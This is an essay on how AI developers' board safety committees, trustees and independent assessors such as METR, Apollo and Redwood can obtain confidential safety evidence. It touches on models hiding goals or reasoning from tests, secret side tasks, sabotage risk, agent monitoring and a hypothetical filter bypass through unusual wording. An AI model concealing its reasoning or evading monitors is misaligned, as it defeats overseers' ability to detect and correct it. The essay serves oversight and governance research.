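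NDTV Profit reported that the framework could give officials access to a model for up to 30 days. An SSC member without clearance could learn that officials had reviewed Astra, but not what score would have worried them. She could still ask to read OpenAI's copy of the draft framework, because it is not classified. If the government gave OpenAI the draft on condition that only a few named people see it, the company should tell the SSC about that condition.

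Directors will soon need clearer rules on confidentiality, because companies that signed the September accord with the White House aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The accord covers controls against cyber, biological and chemical threats, areas where secrecy is most common.

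### Tools for sharing sensitive information

Most sensitive documents can reach a committee in some form. The usual tools for sharing them differ in how much the reader learns and how easily a company can abuse each tool.

A non-disclosure agreement lets a developer share information with someone who promises not to pass it on, but a very broad one can stop that person from warning anybody. OpenAI's exit agreements threatened former employees with the loss of their equity if they criticised the company, a practice OpenAI dropped in 2024 after journalists exposed it. California's SB-53 bars developers from using contracts to stop certain safety employees from reporting catastrophic risks, but this probably doesn't protect trustees or outside advisers. Their agreements should say that they may speak to the rest of the committee, its lawyer and regulators.

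A need-to-know list names the people who may see a document. A manager who thinks of the SSC as a formality may leave its members off. Listing "all members of the SSC" by default would prevent this. Management would then have to justify removing a member, instead of waiting for one to ask for access.

When sensitivity is the only problem, a committee should usually prefer the original document with redactions to a summary. A director who sees a black bar on a page knows that something is missing and can ask what it was, whereas a well-written summary gives her no sign that anything was left out.

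In a reading room, people can read a document but not take it away. Members of the European Parliament read confidential texts of a proposed trade deal with the United States this way, without phones or other devices. A reading room works well for a short, dangerous document, such as one that explains exactly how to get past a safeguard. It is a bad way to share a 300-page test report, which directors need to compare with earlier papers and discuss with their staff.

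The SSC should also receive a list of everything management has withheld, giving the reason for each decision, who made it, and when it expires. Without this list, directors can only ask for documents they happen to know about. Lawyers in US court cases already have to describe documents they withhold as privileged, in enough detail for the other side to challenge the claim.

### Directors who run customers or competitors

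A director's other job can give a company a legitimate reason to withhold information from them. David Vélez, who runs the digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, who runs the bank BNY, joined both OpenAI boards after the restructuring. Not For Private Gain points out that their companies are significant OpenAI customers. Adam D'Angelo, a member of the SSC in 2024, runs Quora, whose app Poe offers OpenAI's models alongside those of its competitors. None of this shows that any of them has misused information.

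Suppose OpenAI discovers that a coding agent its business customers use can leak their passwords, and that a fix will take a week. A director who runs a bank that uses the agent would want to switch it off there at once. If she does, her bank gains an advantage from confidential information, and other people may notice and start looking for the flaw. If she doesn't, she knowingly leaves her bank exposed. OpenAI would have a good reason to keep the details from her until it could warn every customer, though a week is a long time to leave them all at risk.

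Members with a conflict of interest should recuse themselves, which means staying out of the discussion and not receiving its papers. The chair should decide what the conflict covers, because management could exaggerate it to get rid of a difficult director. In this example, the conflict covers the leak and any negotiations with her bank, but not the biological tests of an unreleased model. She should know when the company is withholding a paper and, in general terms, why. The other members should receive the paper in full.

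Recusal works badly when a member's conflict of interest affects most of the committee's work. Eric Schmidt, then Google's chief executive, joined Apple's board in 2006. As Google moved into phones and operating systems, he had to leave more and more of the board's discussions, and in 2009 he resigned. A director who ran another AI developer would have the same problem on the SSC, where nearly every paper describes an unreleased model, so it would be better not to appoint one.

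### What SB-53 lets developers redact

SB-53 has the clearest legal rules on redaction for AI developers. The law (text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) allows a developer to redact the documents it must publish, such as its safety framework and its reports on new models. It may do so only when this is necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with another law.

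The developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why, and keep the unredacted information for five years. This lets someone check a redaction later. But the developer has to describe a redaction only as far as the reasons for secrecy allow, so the explanation may be very short.

Other companies' secrets are a harder case because SB-53 permits a developer to redact its own trade secrets but does not mention those of its partners, as Martinez points out in the *American University Business Law Review*. Non-disclosure agreements usually allow disclosures required by law, but this exception may not cover disclosures that SB-53 leaves to the developer's discretion. A developer could argue that other laws require it to redact a partner's secrets, but Martinez considers it uncertain which justifications would be enough.

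California law also exempts developers' quarterly summaries of the risks from internal use, and reports of critical safety incidents, from public records requests. Within the state's Office of Emergency Services, only staff with a specific need to know may see the summaries. From 2027, an annual public report will give anonymised totals for the incidents.

These rules apply to what a developer publishes, so none of them gives it a reason to redact papers for its own board. The SSC could reasonably ask for the unredacted version of every document OpenAI publishes under SB-53, since the company has to keep the redacted information anyway. Directors should also receive the explanation that the public gets for each redaction.

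### What developers should disclose about internal models

Charnock and colleagues examine how much developers could reveal about the models they use internally for sensitive work, such as AI research or maintaining important infrastructure. They divide the information into four categories and propose a way to handle the risks of each.

| Category | Examples of what to disclose | Main risks | Proposed handling |
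|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How internal models differ from public ones; how much of the company's internal computing they use | Revealing research strategy; pushing competitors to speed up | General figures for the public; details first for auditors and regulators |
| Usage | Which tasks the models do; how much human review they get | Revealing how the company works; bad publicity | A general description for the public; specific processes for trusted outsiders |
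| Safety measures | What monitoring exists; how staff have tried to defeat it | Showing attackers or misaligned models where the gaps are | Redacted accounts for the public; details through secure document systems |
| Governance | Which uses are forbidden; who has access; how the company responds to worrying behaviour | Embarrassment; giving other developers an excuse to do no better | A summary for the public; confidential reviews by outsiders |

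If developers won't disclose everything, Charnock and colleagues would start with four items: the worrying behaviours the company monitors and how it plans to respond, the differences in ability between internal and public models, the safety measures in place, and the share of changes to the training process that human experts review. They chose these because they expect disclosing them to bring large benefits and small risks. The SSC could ask for all four immediately, since most of the risks they list come from publication.

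The paper distinguishes training a model to behave well from detecting when it misbehaves. Describing the training in general terms rarely exposes a weakness, but describing a particular monitor might. Security is therefore a much better reason for withholding a monitor's settings than for withholding alignment test results.

Charnock and colleagues are probably too optimistic about developers' honesty. They acknowledge that outsiders would struggle to verify a developer's reports, but believe that developers have little incentive to mislead, because their published frameworks create a written record that regulators can later use against them. That record deters a company only if someone is likely to compare it with the facts. The incentive to hide bad results is strongest just before a launch, because any penalty would come long after the sales. Charnock and colleagues also don't estimate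 how often confidential reports leak, so their conclusion that the risks are mostly manageable rests on judgement and on practices in other industries.

### How often Meta answers its Oversight Board

Meta's Oversight Board offers rare numbers on how often a company refuses to answer the body that oversees it. The Board reviews decisions to remove or keep posts on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. It depends on Meta for information much as a safety committee depends on an AI developer, though it has no role in releasing AI models.

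The Oversight Board asked Meta 175 questions for the rulings it published in the fourth quarter of 2022, according to its *Q4 2022 transparency report*. Meta answered 148 in full (85%), 17 in part and 10 not at all. These figures are old, but the Board's *2023 Annual Report* (2024) and *2024 Annual Report* (2025) count recommendations and give no comparable figures for questions.

Meta was less forthcoming about its cross-check programme, which gives posts by celebrities, politicians and other selected users extra review before Meta removes them. It did not fully answer 16 of 74 questions about cross-check (22%), compared with 11 of 101 about individual posts (11%). Unlike most answers about a single post, an answer about cross-check could expose a company-wide practice.

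The Board had already complained in October 2021, after press reports based on leaked documents, that the company had not been fully forthcoming about cross-check. Three months later its co-chair, Helle Thorning-Schmidt, said that Meta still hadn't explained how famous people got protection that others didn't, according to The Star's *Meta oversight board left waiting for answers on celebrity rules* (2022). By the end of 2022, the Board acknowledged that Meta had eventually disclosed significant information.

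Meta left five of the Board's questions about individual posts entirely unanswered. It declined on security grounds to provide its human rights impact assessment for India, and it was unable to say what share of user reports in sub-Saharan Africa it had closed without review. The other three questions were about law enforcement requests concerning drill music, including a request for copies of what London's Metropolitan Police had sent. The Board's report gives no reason for those three refusals.

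The unanswered questions mattered. The India assessment, a whole report on Meta's effects in its largest market by users, counts as only one question out of 101. A safety committee could likewise get 95% of what it asks for and still not receive the most important document.

Partial information can still lead to improvements. According to the Oversight Board's *Q2 2023 Transparency Report*, Meta responded to the Board's recommendations by setting criteria for exempting users from certain enforcement, and the list of exemptions shrank by 55%. Meta also reported clearing the backlog of posts awaiting cross-check review. But the Board had months to ask follow-up questions, while an AI committee may have a week. Meta can also restore or remove a post after a mistake, whereas a developer cannot recall an open-weight model.

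The SSC should keep the same kind of count, with the reason for each refusal. It could publish the totals without revealing any secrets.

### The risks of sharing and of secrecy

Wider circulation makes leaks more likely. As a rough illustration, if each reader independently had a 1% chance per year of leaking a document through carelessness, a hacked laptop or a deliberate decision, the chance of at least one leak in a year among 20 employees would be 1 − 0.99^20, or about 18%. Adding five directors would raise this to about 22%. The increase would be larger if directors were less careful than staff, which is plausible for part-time members who read papers on their own devices.

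Directors sometimes leak. In 2006 Hewlett-Packard discovered that a director had been talking to a journalist about confidential board discussions. The investigation became a bigger scandal than the leak because the company's investigators had obtained directors' and journalists' phone records under false pretences. A company worried about leaks should control copies and devices before it withholds papers from the whole board.

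Leaks vary much more in the harm they could do than in how likely they are. A leaked launch date may cost the company some sales, while leaked instructions for getting past a biological safeguard could help someone kill people. The company has good reason to remove those instructions from directors' papers, but much less reason to remove the fact that the safeguard has failed.

Confidentiality can also make reports more candid. Charnock and colleagues warn that pressure to publish could discourage developers from examining their own practices closely. Staff will probably write more frankly for a committee that keeps their reports confidential than for a public web page. This is a good argument for keeping the SSC's papers private, but only if directors receive the frank version.

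Secrecy can distort the evidence a committee sees even if nobody intends to deceive it. A developer can safely describe a safeguard that works, but describing one that fails may help attackers, so unfavourable findings are more likely to count as sensitive. Suppose a developer has 80 favourable findings and 20 unfavourable ones, and its security team withholds, for defensible reasons, 5% of the favourable findings and half of the unfavourable ones. The committee then sees 76 favourable findings and 10 unfavourable ones, so the unfavourable share falls from 20% to about 12%.

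The case for sharing information with directors is much stronger than the case for withholding it, except for a small amount of material that would be dangerous in anyone's hands. The balance is closer for outside panels and the public, because they can't stop a release and because there are more of them, which makes a leak or misuse more likely. When even the directors can't see some material, an outside reviewer can check what the company removed.

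### One safeguard weakness in four versions

In a hypothetical example, a developer nine days from a launch tests a filter meant to block dangerous biology questions. Of the 1,000 test questions, 900 use ordinary wording, and the filter blocks 891 of those, or 99%. The other 100 use an unusual wording that one tester found after two days of trying, and the filter blocks only 60.

After staff retrain the filter, it blocks 96 of the same 100. The head of testing wants to delay the launch to try other wordings, but the product manager wants to keep the date.

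| Reader | What this version includes | What it leaves out | What the reader can decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director on a board committee | Both sets of results, before and after the fix; how long the weakness took to find; specialists' view of the harm; the disagreement about the date | The exact wording, which is available in a reading room | Whether to launch, delay or demand another test |
| Trustee | The same results; the specialists' view; the board's decision and reasons; the disagreement | The exact wording and the filter's design | Whether to challenge the board's decision, and later whether to keep the directors |
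| Outside adviser | The exact wording, the filter's responses and how staff fixed it | The launch date, customers' names and the internal disagreement | Whether the fix is likely to work against similar wordings |
| Public, after the fix | The type of weakness, the results before and after, and a note explaining the redaction | The exact wording and technical details | Whether to trust the product more or less, and what to ask the company |

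The adviser sees more technical detail than the director because the adviser has to answer a technical question. The filter may have learned to recognise the 100 test questions without getting better at spotting similar ones, and only someone who knows their wording can look for variations. But the adviser can't say whether the launch should go ahead without knowing what other safeguards exist or how many people will get access.

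The director can decide without knowing the wording, as long as the paper gives the two sets of results separately. Before the fix, the filter blocked 951 of the 1,000 questions in the two sets combined, or about 95%. That figure is accurate but would badly mislead her, because an attacker who knows the unusual wording will use it every time, and 40 of the 100 questions with that wording got through. A security officer who removed every reference to the wording could easily leave only the 95% figure.

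The trustee's version supports slower decisions. Members of a body like Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) could ask why the board overruled the head of testing and consider the answer when they next choose a director. They couldn't tell from this version whether the fix was sound, so they would also need the adviser's conclusion.

The public should get its version once the fix is in place, because attackers would learn from an earlier announcement that there was something to find. Customers and researchers could then see that the company tests its safeguards and admits when they fail, though they would have to take the 96% on trust. If the company launched before fixing the filter and published only the 95%, public safety might justify hiding the wording, but not misleading readers about the risk.

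## Using independent reviewers to check confidential evidence

Some evidence is too sensitive for a committee to read, and much more is too long. An independent assessor, meaning an outside organisation with access to a developer's models or records, can read it on the committee's behalf. The assessor keeps the evidence confidential and reports whether the developer's summary is fair, whether the evidence supports its conclusion, and whether the developer had good reasons for what it removed. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes a similar purpose for outside assessments, which is to confirm safety claims or add evidence about them, and to protect against blind spots.

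### How a review works

The reviewer compares the full document with the version the committee or the public will see. She then asks for the evidence behind the most important claims, questions the staff who produced it, and writes up her conclusions without the confidential details.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) judged redactions by four tests: how much the company removed, whether its stated reasons were good, whether it fairly balanced its own interests against the public's, and whether the missing passages mattered to the conclusion. The last test is the most useful for a committee, because a company can have a good reason to hide a passage that the whole argument depends on. METR found that only a few redacted details mattered to the conclusion, such as an estimate of how much more computing power had gone into a newer model. At METR's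 suggestion, Anthropic added a note to the public report describing what it had shared.

A reviewer with little time may have to check only a sample of the withheld passages. Suppose a company withholds 200 passages from its directors, 10 of them without justification. If the reviewer checks 30 at random, she has about an 81% chance of finding at least one of the 10, and finding one should make the directors suspicious of the rest. But the chance that her sample includes any particular passage, such as the page on a failed safeguard, is only 15%. She should therefore read everything withheld about safeguards and incidents, and sample only from the remainder.

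### Terms that decide what a review is worth

A reviewer who hopes for another contract has a reason to go easy on the developer. Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture to assess it, although the two companies already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that reviewers should have no other significant business with the developer. Anthropic and OpenAI also choose their own reviewers, which experts raised as a concern in Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. For reviews done on behalf of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC), it would be better if the committee chose the reviewer and the OpenAI Foundation paid.

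The reviewer also needs access to the evidence behind the summary, including raw results and monitoring records, and to the people who ran the tests. If management chooses which documents she sees, she can judge only whether the summary matches those documents.

Who receives the report matters just as much. Between 21 July and 11 August 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, tested the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents. OpenAI received a 61-page report and the public received a broad summary, according to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The article does not mention the SSC, whose members should have read the full report because they rely on that monitoring whenever they approve a release. A simple rule would be for the reviewer to send the full report to the committee's chair and to management on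 the same day.

Management should be able to correct errors and remove dangerous details, but not to approve the conclusions. METR (2026) disclosed at the top of its June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the post. Lawyers may need to check that a post follows a confidentiality agreement, but it is less clear why a communications team should review or approve it.

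The reviewer's report should list everything the reviewer asked for and did not get. In the test of OpenAI's monitoring, METR and Redwood could not independently disclose OpenAI's redactions, though they expected more transparency in future. METR proposed in October that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and access limits.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports

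In 2025, METR reviewed Anthropic's report on sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, which is the risk that a model acts on its own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. METR read the unredacted report, a critical draft review by one of Anthropic's teams, samples of test data, and internal evidence on whether Opus 4 had crossed a capability threshold. It agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low and found the redactions justified on balance.

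The most valuable part of the review was METR's checklist of the assumptions its assessment depended on. METR asked Anthropic to confirm or deny each one. Anthropic first indicated that its training had put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought. Such pressure can teach a model to hide its reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. Anthropic apparently had not looked closely enough at first, and METR does not suggest that anyone misled it. A director who read the first draft would have had no reason to ask about the pressure.

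METR also wanted to interview employees who had not seen their employer's answers. Anthropic posted an open call for volunteers and let METR contact them privately, but METR interviewed only one before publishing. It noticed no substantial inconsistencies, but one volunteer's interview is weak evidence. METR also could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of computing power.

An earlier version of the review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones. The final version listed three significant issues and nine minor ones, partly because Anthropic had improved its report. A committee should see both versions of the review, because the corrected mistakes show how carefully Anthropic wrote its first draft.

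#### Claude Opus 4.6

METR was less comfortable with the next report. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), it agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was "very low but not negligible", but was uncertain about Anthropic's claim that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide bad goals from the company's tests. METR had few complaints about the five redactions. It said Anthropic had labelled one passage as intellectual property when it was only commercially sensitive, and could have published part of another with little downside.

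Private correspondence with Anthropic changed METR's view in ways the report alone could not have. Anthropic told METR that an experiment testing whether the model could secretly complete a suspicious side task had methodological problems and had probably made the model look too capable. This slightly reassured METR about the model, but also made METR slightly more inclined to expect undetected problems in Anthropic's other experiments.

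METR reviewed the section of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report on the danger that a model could automate research and development. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey that asked 16 employees whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The company reported that no participant believed the model met this threshold. Five had at first given answers that implied more risk, as Anthropic had disclosed elsewhere, and staff had contacted them to clarify. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) explains that one of the five never directly answered the question. The correct result was therefore 15 answers of "unlikely" and one missing.

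The questionnaire itself was a bigger problem. Its lowest option was a chance of less than 50%, so if all 15 employees had thought there was a 40% chance that the model met the threshold, Anthropic could still have reported that none of them believed it did. The title and wording also hinted at the answer the company expected. A committee that read only "none of the participants" could not have discovered this, but an outsider with the questionnaire could see it quickly.

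METR agreed that the risk was very low, but it relied on its own tests and on the absence of public reports that the model had automated any important field since its release, rather than on Anthropic's evidence. METR (2026) wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had been limited to what was in the report. In March, METR (2026) made a similar point about sabotage, saying that it would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

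This is a serious limitation for a release committee, because a model that has not launched has no record of harmless public use. If directors had asked METR the same question before launch, they might well have got the opposite answer. A manager could also truthfully tell directors that "METR agreed with our conclusion" and leave out that METR thought the company's evidence was inadequate.

Reviews also take longer than most release timetables allow. METR took 14 days to send Anthropic a draft of its Opus 4.6 sabotage review, and 39 days to send a draft of its review of the research section. For her report to go out with the committee's papers a week before the meeting, the reviewer needs the company's draft at least three weeks before the meeting, even at METR's faster pace.

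#### METR's access since October 2026

Anthropic had the power to veto publication of both 2026 reviews but did not use it. METR was free to say that the reviews were under way, so people would probably have noticed a veto. Anthropic gave up this power in October. Six METR staff now have Anthropic computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories that it defined in advance, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

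Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic employees may talk to METR as they would to a colleague working on the same risks. No other reviewer discussed here has obtained terms this strong. For example, SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit reviewing the chemical and biological chapter of Anthropic's August Risk Report, still needs the company's approval to publish.

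METR's descriptions of its reviews name Anthropic's staff and the public as readers, but not the company's board or its Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT). Press accounts of the October arrangement don't mention either body. Trustees can read whatever METR publishes, but it is unclear whether they could see redacted passages or question METR in private. Anthropic could settle this by adding a sentence to the agreement that specifies the trustees' access.

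### The Hugging Face investigation

METR and Redwood had much less time when they investigated the July attack on Hugging Face. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), OpenAI first gave their three researchers two days on site, then invited them back twice, for a total of six days. The researchers had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they said had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

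The researchers deserve credit for being open about this. Their findings are still the best outside account of the attack, but some are probably more reliable than others. A person can check a date against a log in minutes, but a claim about why hundreds of agents behaved as they did depends on reading thousands of messages, and software did much of that reading.

METR and Redwood published their findings on 26 August. OpenAI had said that the SSC would oversee its investigation, but the accounts cited here do not show whether METR and Redwood briefed the committee or sent it anything left out of the published report.

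OpenAI's technical contact for the investigators was Tomek Korbak, one of the three safety researchers it dismissed in October, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Reviewers depend heavily on such a contact to find the right records and explain them. If the SSC had its own staff, one of them could share this job so that a review would not suffer when the contact left.

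### OpenAI's agreements of November 2026

In September Altman promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce studies how to test and understand AI models, and Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. The table draws on the terms quoted by thezvi and in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

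| Assessor | What it examines | Length | Who gets the findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Four months, with a team of six | The public, in two reports, after any redactions |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including cases its monitors may have missed | Not stated | The public, after any redactions |
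| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, with about eight more planned for early 2027 | The public, except for results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Not stated | Mainly OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |

None of the quoted terms mentions the SSC. The omission is odd because the committee, unlike most readers of a public report, can stop a release. This matters most for Transluce's work on internal models, like the one behind the July attack, because the public won't see those results.

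Apollo's assessment looks the most useful for directors. It tests four claims: that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it in internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. Directors could read the results much as they would read a safety case. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

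The limits on talking to employees are harder to defend. OpenAI approves in advance which staff Apollo may speak to. If other employees approach Apollo, it must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with them. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, said that no assessor has access to the company's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

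Apollo also can't publish what it learns from conversations unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. The restriction reasonably protects against publishing rumours. But employees are most useful when they know something that no document contains, and Apollo may be unable to publish that information. Since the quoted restriction is on publication, OpenAI could let Apollo tell the SSC in confidence.

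The assessments are also narrow. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment covers less than METR had proposed. thezvi points out that none of the four examines whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which he considers the main job of an evaluator. The SSC needs this check because Apollo might establish that a model behaves well without learning that staff had restarted an evaluation against the company's rules.

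Mother Jones said the arrangement was not truly independent because OpenAI has the final say on much of what the assessors investigate. The published terms largely support this criticism, though the magazine is not neutral, since its parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright. The terms are still better than those METR and Redwood had in the summer, when neither could disclose redactions at all.

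### The White House Accord and audit laws

OpenAI says the November assessments also support its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which it agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls. The other companies that signed in September were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. The Accord is voluntary, so a company that skips an assessment or chooses an easy one risks embarrassment but no legal penalty. The board committees due to review compliance by 31 January 2027 should insist on the assessor's full report. Otherwise, they will have to judge compliance from management's account.

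California's SB-53 requires large developers to describe how they use outside assessors, but it doesn't require them to use any. The EU's Code of Practice calls for its signatories to have independent evaluators test their most capable models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company looks for a qualified evaluator and can't find one.

Illinois' SB 315 differs from the Accord in calling for outside audits through legislation. A company can't drop a statutory audit just because it disliked the last one. But an auditor who checks a developer against its own framework can be only as strict as that framework, so a company could pass by promising little. Stelling and colleagues found that vague commitments make it difficult to determine whether developers have kept them, and an auditor would have the same problem. The SSC should therefore ask an auditor whether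 the framework is good enough, as well as whether staff followed it.

### How clinical trials keep results from the sponsor

Medicine has an older way to get sensitive evidence to a committee without going through the company. Large drug trials often have a data monitoring committee, a group of outside doctors and statisticians who check during the trial whether it is still safe and worthwhile to continue. It typically works like this:

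1. Before the trial, the committee and the sponsor (usually the drug company) agree a charter. It sets out when the committee will meet and what results would lead it to recommend stopping.
2. Patients receive the drug or a comparison treatment at random. The patients, their doctors and the sponsor do not know who gets which.
3. An independent statistician, who has no other role in the trial, holds the code that links each patient to a treatment.
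4. The statistician prepares two reports. The open report covers matters such as recruitment and missing data for all patients together. The closed report compares deaths and side effects between the groups.
5. The committee discusses the open report with the sponsor. The sponsor's staff then leave, and the committee goes through the closed report with the statistician.
6. The committee tells the sponsor whether to continue, change or stop the trial. If it recommends continuing, it gives no results.

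The secrecy protects the trial as well as the patients. A sponsor who knew how the drug was performing might stop the trial too early if the results were good, or change what it measured if they were poor.

On 30 November 2006, Pfizer's chief executive, Jeffrey Kindler, praised the heart drug torcetrapib to investors. Two days later the company ended its development, because the committee monitoring a trial of about 15,000 patients had found 82 deaths among those taking the drug and 51 in the comparison group. Pfizer's managers had not seen these figures, so they could not have softened them before the committee received them.

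Although the sponsor usually pays the committee and picks its members, the route the information takes protects the committee's independence. This is encouraging for AI developers, which will probably keep paying for much of their outside review.

But an AI developer can't be kept from seeing test results the way a drug company can, because it runs most of its own tests and its staff need the results to fix the model. A drug trial also has two randomly assigned groups of patients and an obvious outcome to count, which the AI developer lacks. A count of 82 deaths in one group and 51 in the other is much easier to interpret than a rate of misbehaviour in tests.

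Some of the procedure carries over easily, such as meeting without managers in the room and agreeing in advance what results would stop a release. A developer could also copy part of the secrecy. METR recommended that Anthropic set aside some alignment tests and never use them to improve its models, so that a good score would reflect generally good behaviour rather than practice on the test. An assessor could keep such a set, run it on the final version of the model, and send the results to the SSC before management saw them. If the model failed, the developer would need details to fix it, and the assessor would then have to write new tests. The developer's servers would also process the questions, so the agreement should forbid staff from reading or training on them.

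### Objections to relying on reviewers

Even a nonprofit that takes no money from a developer depends on it for access. Mikita Balesni, one of the researchers OpenAI dismissed, said he had seen outside auditors negotiating with the company over small improvements in access and scope. Auditors in that position may hesitate to publish harsh findings. METR called Anthropic's evidence inadequate in May and received much better access in October, which is mildly reassuring but only one case. The SSC could reduce the pressure by giving a reviewer a fixed two-year term and preventing management from ending the agreement early without the SSC's consent.

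Narrow remits are harder to fix, because no single organisation has expertise in biology, hacking and alignment. METR reviewed only one section of Anthropic's February report and said it lacked expertise in areas such as cybersecurity. Several specialists can each do good work and still leave some claims unchecked. The committee's staff should therefore list the main claims in a release packet and note which outsider, if any, has checked each one. Directors would learn more from seeing which claims no outsider has checked than from another favourable review of a claim that two assessors had already examined.

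Directors might also be too reassured by the presence of outside reviewers. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," said Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, though he would still rather have six than none. Anthropic compares METR's role to that of the examiners bank regulators station inside large banks, but Krell replied that those banks get whole teams, with rotating staff and decades of established practice.

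Apollo's team at OpenAI has six members, who together could work about 960 hours a month, or 3% of the time available to the roughly 200 people who work on safety there. A team this small can find real problems, but it can't establish that there are no others, so its report should state what the team did not examine as prominently as what it found.

Developers mainly worry that evaluators could take secrets to a competitor. This is reasonable, particularly when the same organisation works for two rivals, as METR does for Anthropic and OpenAI. Companies already have good ways to limit the risk. In the test of OpenAI's monitoring, employees accompanied the researchers on site, and the researchers' computers never left the premises. METR at first restricted Anthropic's 2025 material to a small team. These concerns don't justify keeping the findings from directors, who are already bound to confidentiality.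 If OpenAI trusts Apollo with its unreleased models and training data, it can also let Apollo talk to the SSC.
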